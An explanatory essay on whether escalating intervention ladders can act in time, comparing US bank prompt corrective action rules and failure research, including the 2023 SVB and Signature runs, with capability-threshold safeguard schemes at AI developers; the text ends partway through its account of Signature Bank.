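# Gradual decline and sudden failure: can escalating intervention ladders act in time in banking and AI?

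## How an escalating ladder works and how much time it needs

An escalating intervention ladder is a set of measures, announced in advance, that become stricter as a firm's measured condition worsens. A trigger, which can be a measured value or an event, moves the firm from one step, or rung, to another. The authorities may respond to mild deterioration with measures such as a ban on dividends or an order to write a recovery plan, and to severe deterioration by eventually closing the firm. US bank regulators have used such a ladder for more than three decades. Since 2023, several developers of advanced artificial intelligence have published similar schemes, which require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a certain level of ability.

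An escalating ladder works only if the firm stays on each rung long enough for an overseer to notice the problem, choose a measure and see it take effect. A regulator has that time when a bank declines over three years, but not when it collapses over a weekend.

Prompt corrective action (PCA), the US ladder for insured banks, became law in 1991. Its triggers are capital ratios, so how it works depends on what bank capital is.

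### Capital, solvency and liquidity

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of loans, bonds and cash and owes its depositors $95 million. The remaining $5 million belongs to the owners and is the bank's capital. Capital absorbs losses, so if borrowers fail to repay $3 million, the depositors lose nothing and the owners' stake shrinks to $2 million. If the loss is $6 million, the bank owes $1 million more than it owns. It is then insolvent, and someone other than the owners has to bear the difference. In the United States, much of that cost falls on the Deposit Insurance Fund. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, uses this fund to repay customers of failed banks, generally up to $250,000 each.

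Liquidity, by contrast, is the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. The same bank may keep only $10 million in cash. If depositors ask for $20 million in one afternoon, it has to borrow or sell bonds and loans, perhaps at poor prices, and any loss on the sale reduces its capital. A solvent bank can therefore run out of cash, and raising cash quickly can make it insolvent. The classic case is a run, in which many depositors withdraw at once because each expects the others to withdraw or the bank to fail.

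A capital ratio is capital as a share of assets, so the bank in the example starts at 5%. The most basic version is the leverage ratio, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) defines as tier 1 capital (mostly common shares and retained profits) divided by the bank's average total assets. Other ratios use risk-weighted assets, where a government bond counts for little or nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full.

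### The five categories

The statute, section 1831o of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, creates five capital categories and leaves regulators to fix most of the numbers. The thresholds in force in June 2026 are these:

| Category | Tier 1 leverage ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Total risk-based ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 6.5% or more | 8% or more | 10% or more |
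| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 4.5% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 4% | below 4.5% | below 6% | below 8% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 3% | below 3% | below 4% | below 6% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank is well capitalized only if it meets every ratio in the first row, and it is undercapitalized if it misses any single minimum. Tangible equity, the measure in the last row, is tier 1 capital plus certain preferred shares. For a bank that has issued none of those shares, the leverage thresholds and the tangible equity threshold are on practically the same scale: 5, 4, 3 and 2 percent.

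No insured bank, on any rung, may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. A bank that drops from well to adequately capitalized needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits. An intermediary gathers these deposits from savers elsewhere, who tend to withdraw them quickly.

The heavier obligations begin below 4%. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital, limit its growth, and get approval before it buys another company, opens a branch or enters a new line of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. At the significantly undercapitalized level, the regulator must take at least one further step from a list that includes ordering the bank to sell new shares, forcing a merger, capping the interest it pays on deposits and dismissing directors. Senior executives lose their bonuses and pay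 rises unless the regulator consents. A bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan, or to carry it out, faces the same treatment even if its ratio is still above 3%.

The deadlines matter as much as the thresholds. Under the U.S. Code, a capital plan is generally due within 45 days, and the regulator generally has 60 days to act on it. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and winds it up or sells it. If the FDIC agrees, the regulator can instead appoint a conservator, who keeps the bank running. The regulator may also choose another course if the FDIC agrees and the regulator explains in writing why it is better, but that choice lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached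 that level, a receiver must take over. To qualify for the only exception, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must certify that the bank is viable, among other requirements.

### Acting early, and limiting the freedom to wait

Congress wrote these rules toward the end of a banking crisis. According to the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions closed or received financial assistance between 1980 and 1994, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Critics blamed part of this cost on forbearance, the regulators' habit of giving troubled banks more time in the hope that they would recover.

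Waiting to intervene was costly because deposit insurance encourages the owners of a nearly insolvent bank to gamble. They have little of their own money left to lose. If a risky bet pays off, they keep the bank, and if it fails, the insurance fund takes most of the loss. The longer the bank stays open, the more of these bets it can make.

PCA was meant to deal with both problems. One aim was to act while a bank still had capital to absorb its own losses, which is why the last threshold is 2% of total assets and not zero. In principle, a bank closed at that point still has two dollars of capital for every hundred dollars of assets. Regulators chose the lowest critical level the law allowed. They could have set it as high as 65% of the minimum leverage requirement, which comes to 2.6% with a 4% minimum.

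The other aim was to take some of the decisions away from regulators. The basic restrictions on an undercapitalized bank apply automatically by law as soon as the bank has notice of its category. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had argued in 1991 for "tripwires" that would compel action. The banking agencies objected that fixed rules would constrain judgments that should depend on each bank's circumstances, and doubted that anyone could quantify something like the quality of management. GAO answered that tripwires would reduce discretion without eliminating it. The resulting law is a compromise in which regulators can still choose among measures, extend the closure deadline with reasons, or treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures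 and capital category definitions*, allows that last step when a bank has not corrected a poor examination rating, for instance on liquidity or management, but the Federal Reserve may not move a bank into the critical category on such grounds.

Congress chose capital as the trigger because it regarded capital as a strong and objective sign of a bank in trouble. Capital is also a late sign, because problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before they reduce its capital (GAO, *Bank Regulation*, 2011).

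### The time condition

The Senate committee that reported on the 1991 bill reasoned that the better capitalized a bank is, the longer regulators have to assess and resolve its problems. That is true only if capital drains slowly. The FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General suggest that the long, gradual economic decline of the 1980s probably encouraged the expectation that a bank would decline slowly, moving down one category at a time and leaving time for each correction to work.

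The assumption is easy to write down. Let the rungs lie *g* percentage points apart and let the bank's ratio fall by *v* points a month. The bank then spends *g/v* months on a rung. Let *R* be the response time, which is the time needed to measure the change, decide on a measure and have it take effect. The ladder can act in time on that rung only if

*g/v* > *R*.

With PCA's leverage thresholds, *g* is one percentage point. The response time has to be estimated from the rules and a guess about how long a remedy takes to work.

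A hypothetical bank has a leverage ratio of exactly 4% on December 31, which still counts as adequately capitalized, and loses capital steadily from then on. It reports its condition each quarter in a Call Report. FFIEC (2026), the interagency council behind the reporting forms, gives most banks 30 days after the quarter ends to file. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank normally counts as notified of its new category on the date the report is due. So a fall that begins on January 1 first shows up in the figures for March 31 and has legal consequences on April 30. The capital plan is due 45 days later, and the regulator's answer 60 days after that. The example then allows the bank only three months to find investors, which is a generous assumption. The table follows two versions of this bank, one losing 0.05 percentage points a month and the other 0.5.

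| Date | What happens | Slow fall | Fast fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 | Last report above the trigger | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| March 31 | Quarter ends | 3.85% | 2.5% |
| April 30 | Report due, automatic restrictions begin | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| June 14 | Capital plan due | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| August 13 | Regulator's answer due | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| November 13 | New capital arrives | 3.5% | −1.2% |

The whole response takes a little over ten months. The slowly falling bank takes 1/0.05 = 20 months to fall from 4% to 3%, so the new money arrives with more than nine months to spare, and the ladder works as Congress intended.

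The fast bank spends two months on each rung. Its reports never show it as merely undercapitalized, because the first bad one already shows a ratio of 2.5%. By the day that report is due, the true ratio has reached the critical level. The next report, for June 30, shows 1% and is due at the end of July. The 90-day limit for closing the bank therefore runs out in late October, but its capital is gone by the end of August. If the regulator used all the time the rules allow, the insurance fund would take a loss even though officials met every deadline.

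Dividing the gap by the response time gives the fastest decline the ladder can handle. With a gap of one point and a response time of about ten months, the full sequence of plan, approval and new capital works only for banks losing less than roughly 0.1 points a month. Each measure on the ladder has its own response time. The automatic restrictions need no decision, so their delay is at most the four months that measurement takes, and the limit rises to 0.25 points a month.

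The rules allow a faster response. A bank must tell its regulator within 15 days of any material event that would put it in a lower category. The regulator normally gives a bank at least 14 days to respond to a proposed order, but it can skip that step and issue an order that binds immediately. Using both rules, it could in principle have an order in force about two weeks after the event. That would keep pace with a fall of two points a month, at least for orders to stop something, such as dividends or new lending. Measuring and deciding can shrink to days, but when the order is to raise capital, the third part of the response time may hardly shrink at all, because somebody has to be willing to buy shares in a failing bank. The 15-day rule may also do little to speed up the response to a steady decline, which may contain no single event that anyone would recognize as material.

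### Three kinds of suddenness

The fast bank in the table has a ratio that falls continuously, with reports that lag behind it. Real failures that look sudden are more varied. It helps to ask what an overseer would have seen with perfect daily measurements.

**Sudden change in condition.** The underlying condition changes faster than anyone can respond, so even a perfect instrument would give too little warning. In banking, an economic shock can cut the value of a bank's assets within weeks. The Treasury warned in a 1991 study, months before PCA became law, that such a shock could keep the FDIC from resolving a bank early enough to avoid a loss. In AI, a model might be unable to break into a company network when its developer tests it in March, but able to do so after three more weeks of training. The security controls the developer would want around such a model might take six months to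 build. The ladder fails in these cases because its measures are too slow, even if the trigger fires on the right day.

Sometimes the condition changes slowly, but the measurement that triggers intervention changes all at once. Republic First Bank of Philadelphia had a leverage ratio of 4.43% at the end of 2023. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024), the bank concluded in April 2024 that it would probably have to sell its bonds before their prices recovered. It then had to count the losses on them, and its ratio fell to −3.97%. Those losses had already exceeded $530 million in September 2023, but accounting rules had let the bank leave most of them out of its capital.

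Gradual improvement in an AI model's skill can also produce a steep rise in its test score. Suppose a test asks a model to add long numbers and gives credit only if all twenty digits of the answer are right. If the model's errors on the digits are independent, then at 80% accuracy per digit it gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time (0.8 to the twentieth power). At 90% it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. If a ladder's trigger were based on that score, most of the progress would show up only at the end.

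In both examples there was time to act, but the trigger came too late. More frequent reports would have helped little, because under the same accounting rules a bank's leverage ratio would have looked reassuring until the last day, even if the bank had published it every morning.

**Sudden trigger of a slow weakness.** A weakness builds slowly until an outside event turns it into failure within days. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes how Silicon Valley Bank built up unrealized losses on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, while relying heavily on deposits above the insurance limit. Its parent company still reported a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, but California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency. In AI, a developer might let its computer security fall behind its models' abilities for a year without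 visible harm, until an intruder copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in a single night.

A ladder fails in these cases because no rung corresponds to the weakness. PCA has thresholds for capital but none for the share of deposits likely to flee, so Silicon Valley Bank could become fragile over several years without triggering it. The date of the outside event is also unpredictable. An overseer can know that a bank would not survive a run without knowing whether one will come next week or never, which makes it hard to justify a costly order today.

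A single failure can have more than one cause. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio, like Republic First's, did not fully reflect its bond losses, so the bank had a measurement problem as well as a run. Separating the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. Faster decisions help when conditions change quickly, but they cannot make up for a trigger based on an inaccurate measure.

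### Capability thresholds in AI

The closest AI equivalent to a capital trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add protection against theft, filter dangerous requests, or hold the model back until those defenses are ready. The test serves the same purpose as a bank's quarterly report, and the tiers of safeguards are the rungs of the ladder.

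The time condition applies to AI with little change. Suppose two thresholds lie 20 points apart on a test and new models gain two points a month. The developer has ten months between them, which is enough if the next tier of safeguards takes six months to build. If models gain five points a month, the developer has only four months, which is too short. The interval between tests adds to the response time, just as the wait for a Call Report does. Some AI developers measure that interval in effective compute rather than months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and they use it on the theory that a model's ability tracks computation more closely than it tracks time.

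In other respects the comparison is loose. The biggest difference is that a bank becomes dangerous as its capital shrinks, while an AI model becomes dangerous as its ability rises. Capital absorbs losses, so a regulator who watches it is watching the bank's cushion. Ability provides no cushion, so a developer that wants one has to create a safety margin by setting the trigger some distance below the level at which danger begins.

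Capital also has a natural zero, because a bank is insolvent when its debts exceed its assets. People argue about what the assets are worth, but they agree on where the line is. There is no such line for the ability at which an AI model becomes dangerous, because that depends on what people try to do with the model and how well the rest of the world defends itself. The threshold is therefore a judgment, and it may be too high or too low. Ability is also measured less reliably than capital, since a test only shows what a model did under the test conditions, and someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it later.

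The incentives also differ. A bank usually moves down PCA's ladder because its business is going badly, whereas an AI developer moves up its ladder by succeeding, since the abilities that cross a threshold are often close to the ones customers pay for. The developer may also have written the threshold and run the test itself, while Congress created PCA because it did not trust even outside regulators to act promptly when they were free to wait. A bank can return to a higher category if new investors restore its capital. A developer can also reverse course by withdrawing a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen.

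## US bank failures up to 2011: long decline and late intervention

Most American banks that failed were more like the slow bank in the earlier example than the fast one. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) follows about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024 and counts 5,120 failures. Its data cover national banks, which hold a federal charter, up to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959. The decades before federal deposit insurance began in 1934 are useful for testing whether panics often caused healthy banks to fail, because depositors could lose their savings and had good reason to run.

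### Years of visible decline

The typical failing bank first grew quickly. Between ten and three years before failure, its assets rose by 34% after inflation, mostly because it made new loans, and in the last two years they shrank. Since 1959, real estate loans have grown fastest. In the five years before failure, the share of loans in or close to default rose by about 10 percentage points, the bank set money aside for the losses, its income fell, and its capital dropped by about 8% of assets.

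The bank's funding gets worse at the same time. Checking deposits are cheap and tend to stay put, but a failing bank relies more and more on time deposits, which pay higher interest for a fixed term, and on borrowing from other institutions. In the modern data, this "noncore funding" grows by 18% of assets over the final decade. The extra interest reduces income, which weakens the bank further. Meanwhile, insured depositors, who have little to fear, put more money in.

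All of this appears in public accounts, so Correia and colleagues could test how well a few simple measures predict failure, mainly a bank's income, noncore funding and recent growth, and the state of the economy. In the modern data, a bank in the worst 5% for both income and noncore funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with 1% for the average bank.

The usual score for such a model is how often it rates a randomly chosen bank that failed within a year as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that did not. Guessing gives 50%. The model scored 95% for the period since 1959 and 86% for the period before 1935. For failures within five years, the score for the period since 1959 was still 83%.

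### Runs as the last step

Runs were common before deposit insurance. In failures between 1880 and 1934, deposits fell by an average of 14% between the bank's last report and its closure, compared with 2.5% in failures since 1993. Yet the model predicted failures with large withdrawals about as well as it predicted the rest. If fear alone had often brought down sound banks, as some theories of runs allow, failures would have been more or less random and the accounts would have been a poor guide to them.

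That leaves open the possibility that runs killed weak banks that would otherwise have survived. To check this, the economists looked at what receivers recovered. Suppose a receiver collects a share *c* of the assets on a failed bank's books. Part of the shortfall may be the fault of the closure itself, because the old managers might have collected more; call that loss *l*. A living bank is also worth something beyond its assets, for instance because customers leave cheap deposits there; call that *f*. The bank was insolvent with or without a run if

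*c*(1 + *f*)/(1 − *l*) < *d*,

where *d* is its debts as a share of its assets. Receivers before 1935 collected 52 cents on the dollar on average. If *l* and *f* are both 10%, the left side comes to about 0.64, so a bank with average recoveries was insolvent if it owed more than 64 cents per dollar of assets.

Nobody can observe *l* or *f*, so the share of failures that runs on solvent banks can explain is estimated as a range. If both are zero, 81% of the failed banks were insolvent regardless of any run, and runs on solvent banks can explain less than 8% of failures. If both are 10%, which the economists regard as extreme, that share rises to 22%, which is not trivial. Government examiners of the time blamed runs for less than 2% of the failures they classified.

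Correia and colleagues conclude that runs usually struck banks that were already insolvent, and often determined when they failed. *Bank Failures*, a later review by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), explains why runs seldom caused strong banks to fail. Other banks lent to them, investors put in new money, or they stopped paying out cash until the panic passed. These data do not count a sound bank that closed for two weeks and reopened as a failure, however much the closure harmed its customers, so the finding concerns only why banks fail and gives no reason to think that runs are harmless.

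### Why the ladder acted late

PCA performed badly in the financial crisis that began in 2007, even though a decline that lasts years looks like the ideal case for it. More than 500 insured banks failed. Regulators were supposed to close banks at PCA's last threshold, while they still had two cents of capital per dollar of assets, but the insurance fund lost an average of 23 cents per dollar of assets in failures from 2008 on.

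The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required GAO to examine what PCA had done for the insurance fund and whether its thresholds and other indicators helped regulators deal with likely trouble, according to *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, a summary from the Australian university UNSW. GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that entered the ladder for lack of capital and then failed had caused a loss to the fund. Relative to assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never entered it. The comparison is crude, since the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a ladder that worked in time should have made some visible difference to those losses.

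GAO also tested other indicators and found that measures of earnings and liquidity helped predict failure. It later called for triggers that do not depend on capital.

In the crisis and afterward, failing banks lost capital worth about 9% of assets over their last five years, or 0.15 percentage points a month. Suppose a bank starts with capital of 10% of assets and loses it steadily at that rate. It takes 40 months to reach 4%, where PCA's heavier obligations begin, and only 13 more to reach the closure threshold of 2%. Three quarters of the decline therefore happens before those obligations apply, which partly explains why intervention comes late. The decline is also faster than the roughly 0.1 points a month that PCA's full sequence of measures can handle.

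But regulators do not have to wait for PCA, because they can order a bank to stop unsafe practices at any capital level. The late action therefore has two possible explanations: the trigger lagged behind the bank's real condition, or regulators knew about the trouble and waited. A better trigger would fix a lag but do little about officials who delay using powers they already have.

#### Evidence for a lagging trigger

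*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. In the last year before failure, 87% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so examiners usually knew the bank was in trouble. At least 80% of the failing banks came under some kind of public enforcement action, but only about a quarter received a PCA order.

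The economists say that many banks became critically undercapitalized only just before they failed, which left no time for PCA to work. This is plausible, but some of the pattern results from the law itself, because PCA generally requires regulators to close a bank within 90 days of its reaching the critical level. The count of orders also understates how widely PCA applied, because its automatic restrictions need no order.

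The banks' accounts provide stronger evidence. Banks have considerable freedom to decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad. Failing banks lost nine points of capital in their last five years, and about four of those appeared only after the banks revised reports they had already filed. Revisions became much more likely right after an examination. A bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of lowering its reported capital in the quarter after an examination. A trigger that relied on the banks' first reports would have missed nearly half of the decline.

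#### Evidence that regulators waited

An ideal test of whether regulators delay closing failing banks would give the same bank to two regulators and compare when each closed it. The 2008 crisis came close to providing this test. Many smaller state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Which examiner a bank was due to have in the 18 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 had little to do with the bank's health. The banks due for a federal examiner had looked much like those due for a state one before that period.

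Correia and colleagues estimate that a strict examiner added 3.2 percentage points to a bank's chance of failing by the end of 2013, which averaged 3.4%. Among banks that failed, those with strict examiners closed about 432 days sooner, though that estimate is based on only 116 failures and its margin of error runs from about two months to more than two years. Banks faced the same law and capital thresholds whether or not their examiner was strict, so a lagging trigger alone cannot explain these differences.

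When banks were closed earlier, the insurance fund also lost about 9 cents less per dollar of assets, against an average loss of 22 cents, although this estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The economists roughly calculate that faster closure explains at most a third of the saving. Strict examiners also made banks pay smaller dividends, which kept money in the bank, and they probably closed some banks that were in better shape.

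The experiment does not completely separate the two explanations, because strict examiners also made banks admit more losses, which lowered reported capital and brought the banks closer to the legal thresholds. In the revised summary of their study, Correia and colleagues stress that closure decisions depend on capital figures that supervisors partly produce. Some triggers therefore look slow because an examiner has not yet insisted on a write-down. GAO's 2011 study called capital a late sign of trouble, and also found that regulators acted inconsistently on problems they had spotted well before banks failed.

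Regulators were also slow to notice some problems. In the five years before failure, slightly more than half of examiners' ratings were still 1 or 2, the two best ratings. A model using public accounts predicted failure two or three years ahead slightly better than the ratings did. Examiners' ratings predicted failure best in the final year, when the least time was left to intervene.

### Predicting which bank and predicting when

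Hindsight may explain some of this predictability, because the economists chose the model's variables after seeing the whole history. A forecaster in 1970 might have chosen others. But the modern one-year score barely changed when the economists repeated their test year by year, giving the model only data from earlier years.

A more serious problem is that the score measures only how well the model ranks banks by risk. If the model doubled its estimate of every bank's risk, neither the ranking nor the score would change. A regulator can know that a bank is among the riskiest 5% without knowing when, or whether, it will fail. Even in the group with a 27% chance of failing within three years, nearly three in four banks were still open after that period.

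The model partly predicts the timing of failures across the banking system as a whole. Its forecasts account for 81% of the variation in the yearly failure rate since 1970, but only 38% between 1874 and 1934, when depositors could force banks to fail and the timing was harder to predict. It predicted too few failures for the worst years of the Great Depression.

Regulators mostly choose the date on which a modern bank fails. Of the 557 commercial banks in the supervision study that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. Before 1935, failures were spread almost evenly across the working week. Predicting when a modern bank will fail therefore partly means predicting when an official will decide to close it.

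Late intervention may also partly explain the 95% score. A bank that has been insolvent for two years is easy to identify as a likely failure, and Correia and colleagues suggest that delays by supervisors may make modern failures more predictable. If so, the score overstates how much a regulator could have known when action would have been most useful.

### False alarms

Failures are also rare, which makes even a good warning signal awkward to use. In the modern data about 0.34% of banks fail in a year. Take 10,000 banks, of which 34 will fail in the next 12 months, and let the regulator flag every bank whose predicted risk exceeds some cutoff. At a cutoff of 2%, the model catches 88.9% of the failing banks and wrongly flags only 5.5% of the others. Those rates sound excellent until one counts the banks:

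- failing banks flagged: 34 × 0.889 ≈ 30
- surviving banks flagged: 9,966 × 0.055 ≈ 548

About one in 19 of the 578 banks on the regulator's list will fail within the year. A higher cutoff shortens the list but leaves out more banks that will fail.

| Cutoff for predicted risk | Failing banks flagged, out of 34 | Surviving banks flagged | Share of flagged banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 548 | 5% |
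| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

Even at the strictest cutoff, most of the flagged banks survive the year, and the regulator misses half of the failures. These rates come from testing the model on the same data used to fit it, so it would probably perform slightly worse in real use. The examiners' confidential ratings do better, and can identify around 75% of failures while falsely flagging less than 1% of surviving banks. Here, that would mean flagging about 25 failing banks and fewer than 100 others.

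Some banks counted as false alarms were in real trouble. They may have failed the following year, or survived because the regulator stepped in. The right cutoff also depends on what the regulator does to the banks it flags. Sending examiners to 578 banks to catch 30 failures is expensive but feasible, while closing them all would be absurd.

Supervising a bank too strictly also does harm outside the bank. In the 2008 experiment, strict supervision reduced lending by about 6% by the end of 2013. Some of the lost loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay them, but business lending also fell, and business loans had defaulted less often than real estate loans. By the end of 2018 the difference in lending had almost disappeared.

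## The 2023 bank runs: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic

Regulators usually choose the day on which a modern American bank fails, but in the spring of 2023 depositors forced that choice at three large banks. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, Signature Bank on March 12 and First Republic Bank on May 1. Each had more than $100 billion in assets. SVB and Signature each lost at least a fifth of their deposits in one day, and First Republic lost more than half of its deposits in about two weeks.

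### Why depositors run

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known theory of bank runs in 1983. A bank that has to sell long-term loans and bonds in a hurry to pay depositors may have nothing left for the last people who ask, so each depositor has to guess what the others will do. If the others stay, a depositor loses nothing by staying too, but if they leave, the only safe course is to withdraw before them. Depositors who act on either expectation can make it come true, so a run can destroy a bank that would have paid everyone in full if they had waited.

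A large depositor can have good reason to leave even if it thinks the bank will probably survive. Suppose a company keeps $2 million in one account, of which insurance covers $250,000, and expects to lose 15% of the rest, or $262,500, if the bank fails. If moving the account costs $5,000 in time and trouble, the company should move it as soon as it puts the chance of failure above about 2% (5,000/262,500). A household with $40,000 in the same bank doesn't need to make this calculation, because insurance covers all of its money.

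Rising interest rates make a run easier to start. A bond pays a fixed rate, so its price falls when market rates rise. A ten-year bond bought at a market rate of 1.5% sells for about 80 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4%. If a bank intends to hold the bond until it matures, accounting rules let it keep recording the bond at roughly the price it paid, so the unrealized loss does not reduce the bank's capital ratio.

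The table shows a hypothetical bank with $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. When the bank sells loans in a hurry, it gets only 70 cents on the dollar.

| $ million | Recorded value | Quick sale, low rates | Quick sale, after rates rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-term bonds | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Loans | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 78 |

While rates are low, the bank can pay out $60 million from cash and bonds without a loss. After that it has to sell loans, and selling $26.7 million of them for $18.7 million wipes out its capital. It therefore becomes insolvent once withdrawals reach about $79 million, or 86% of deposits. After rates rise, it loses 20 cents on every dollar of bonds it sells, so selling $40 million of them for $32 million wipes out its capital. Counting its cash, the bank can then pay out only $42 million, or 46% of deposits, before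 it becomes insolvent. The reported capital ratio is 8% in both cases.

Insurance determines how many depositors have a reason to leave. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) reports that about 45% of American bank deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. The invented bank would barely survive losing every uninsured customer if it matched that average. If 94% of its deposits were uninsured, it would fail when about half of those customers left.

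Early models treated bank runs either as coordination failures, as Diamond and Dybvig did, or as responses to real weakness. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) explains that later models allow for both. In the example, the two combine because the bond losses mean that fewer withdrawals would be enough to ruin the bank. The losses do not force anyone to withdraw, but each depositor needs less fear that others will leave before withdrawing makes sense.

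The example leaves out borrowing. A bank can pledge its bonds to the Federal Reserve or another lender and get cash without selling them, if it has arranged this beforehand.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 8 to 10

SVB took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that finance them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that as interest rates rose, unrealized losses on the bonds SVB meant to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later. The bank's capital was $15.5 billion, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

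At 4:06 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, March 8, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold nearly all the bonds it was free to sell, at a loss of $1.8 billion, and wanted to raise about $2 billion in new capital. It also disclosed that customers were withdrawing more than it had forecast. At 4:30 p.m. Silvergate, a much smaller California bank that served crypto-asset firms, announced it was closing down. The rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB that night.

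PCA requires a weak bank to raise capital, but SVB's attempt to do so set off the run. Kelly and Rose give two reasons why investors and customers reacted badly. SVB had lined up only $500 million in advance, which suggested that other investors had looked at its books and declined. Selling one set of bonds also made it more likely that the bank would have to sell the others and take the losses it had so far left out of its capital.

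On Thursday customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's $166 billion in deposits. All of those requests came within eight hours, according to a press release that May from California's bank regulator, DFPI (2023). By the close of business the bank's cash balance was about minus $958 million. SVB and its regulators tried to move collateral so that the bank could borrow, but it still could not settle what it owed at the Federal Reserve, according to DFPI's closure order (DFPI (2023)). Customers had another $100 billion of requests waiting for Friday. California closed the bank that morning at 11:39 Eastern time, before its West Coast offices opened and less than 44 hours after the announcement.

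PCA could not have worked in that time, because even its fastest route to a binding order takes about two weeks. The bank's capital also gave regulators no reason to start PCA earlier. It had $15.5 billion of capital against $209 billion of assets, a ratio of about 7.4%. This is not exactly the leverage ratio that PCA uses, but it is well above the 5% required of a well-capitalized bank.

If the bonds held to maturity are counted at market prices, however, only about $0.3 billion of capital remains. That is less than 0.2% of assets, and PCA's closing threshold is 2%. This calculation is harsh, because it ignores taxes and gives SVB no credit for its cheap deposits. Federal Reserve staff calculated that SVB's unrealized losses had already reached 110% of its capital in the third quarter of 2022. A capital trigger that counted those losses would have fired at least four months before the run.

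### What supervisors knew about SVB

Examiners did not depend on the capital ratio, and they had been finding faults at SVB for years. In May 2021 they nevertheless rated the bank 2 overall and 1, the best possible rating, for liquidity. That year SVB grew large enough to move to a different Federal Reserve team with stricter standards. In November 2021 the new team issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, including defects in its stress tests and its plan for raising emergency cash. SVB ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings.

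The team considered downgrading the bank that autumn, but officials decided to wait about six months and gather more evidence, partly because their colleagues had rated SVB satisfactory so recently. In May 2022 examiners issued three urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit. SVB's overall and management ratings fell to 3 on August 17, 2022, while its liquidity rating fell only from 1 to 2.

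Supervisors then planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that commits a bank to fix its problems. Several offices had to review the text, and they considered waiting for further examinations. When SVB failed, almost seven months after the downgrade, the memorandum was still a draft, according to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* called the agency's own approach "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence. Staff had also felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

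Supervisors took longer just to decide what to do than SVB had left. But signing the draft sooner might not have saved the bank. The draft dealt with concerns from the governance and liquidity examinations, and it is unclear whether it would have made SVB sell bonds or replace its uninsured deposits in time.

Supervisors had also misjudged the danger. In June 2022 a surveillance team at the Federal Reserve in Washington listed SVB's parent among the firms with the largest unrealized losses, and warned that such firms might have to take those losses if depositors withdrew their money. Yet in the August letter to the bank, supervisors counted its large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as a strength. Examiners found in November that SVB's interest rate models were unreliable, and planned to lower its market risk rating in early 2023. A memo of December 1 reported that customers had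 taken out $49 billion that year, an eighth of all the money they kept with SVB or invested through it. In January 2023 supervisors were still not proposing to lower the bank's liquidity rating.

### Signature Bank

Signature, in New York, had bond losses equal to 27% of its equity, much smaller than SVB's. But 89% of its deposits were uninsured, and after Silvergate it was the American bank most associated with crypto-asset firms. On Friday, March 10, customers withdrew $18.6 billion, a fifth of its deposits, in only about 1,600 transactions. Regulators took it over on Sunday. The FDIC, its federal supervisor, had raised concerns about liquidity and management for years but did not substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed (GAO).

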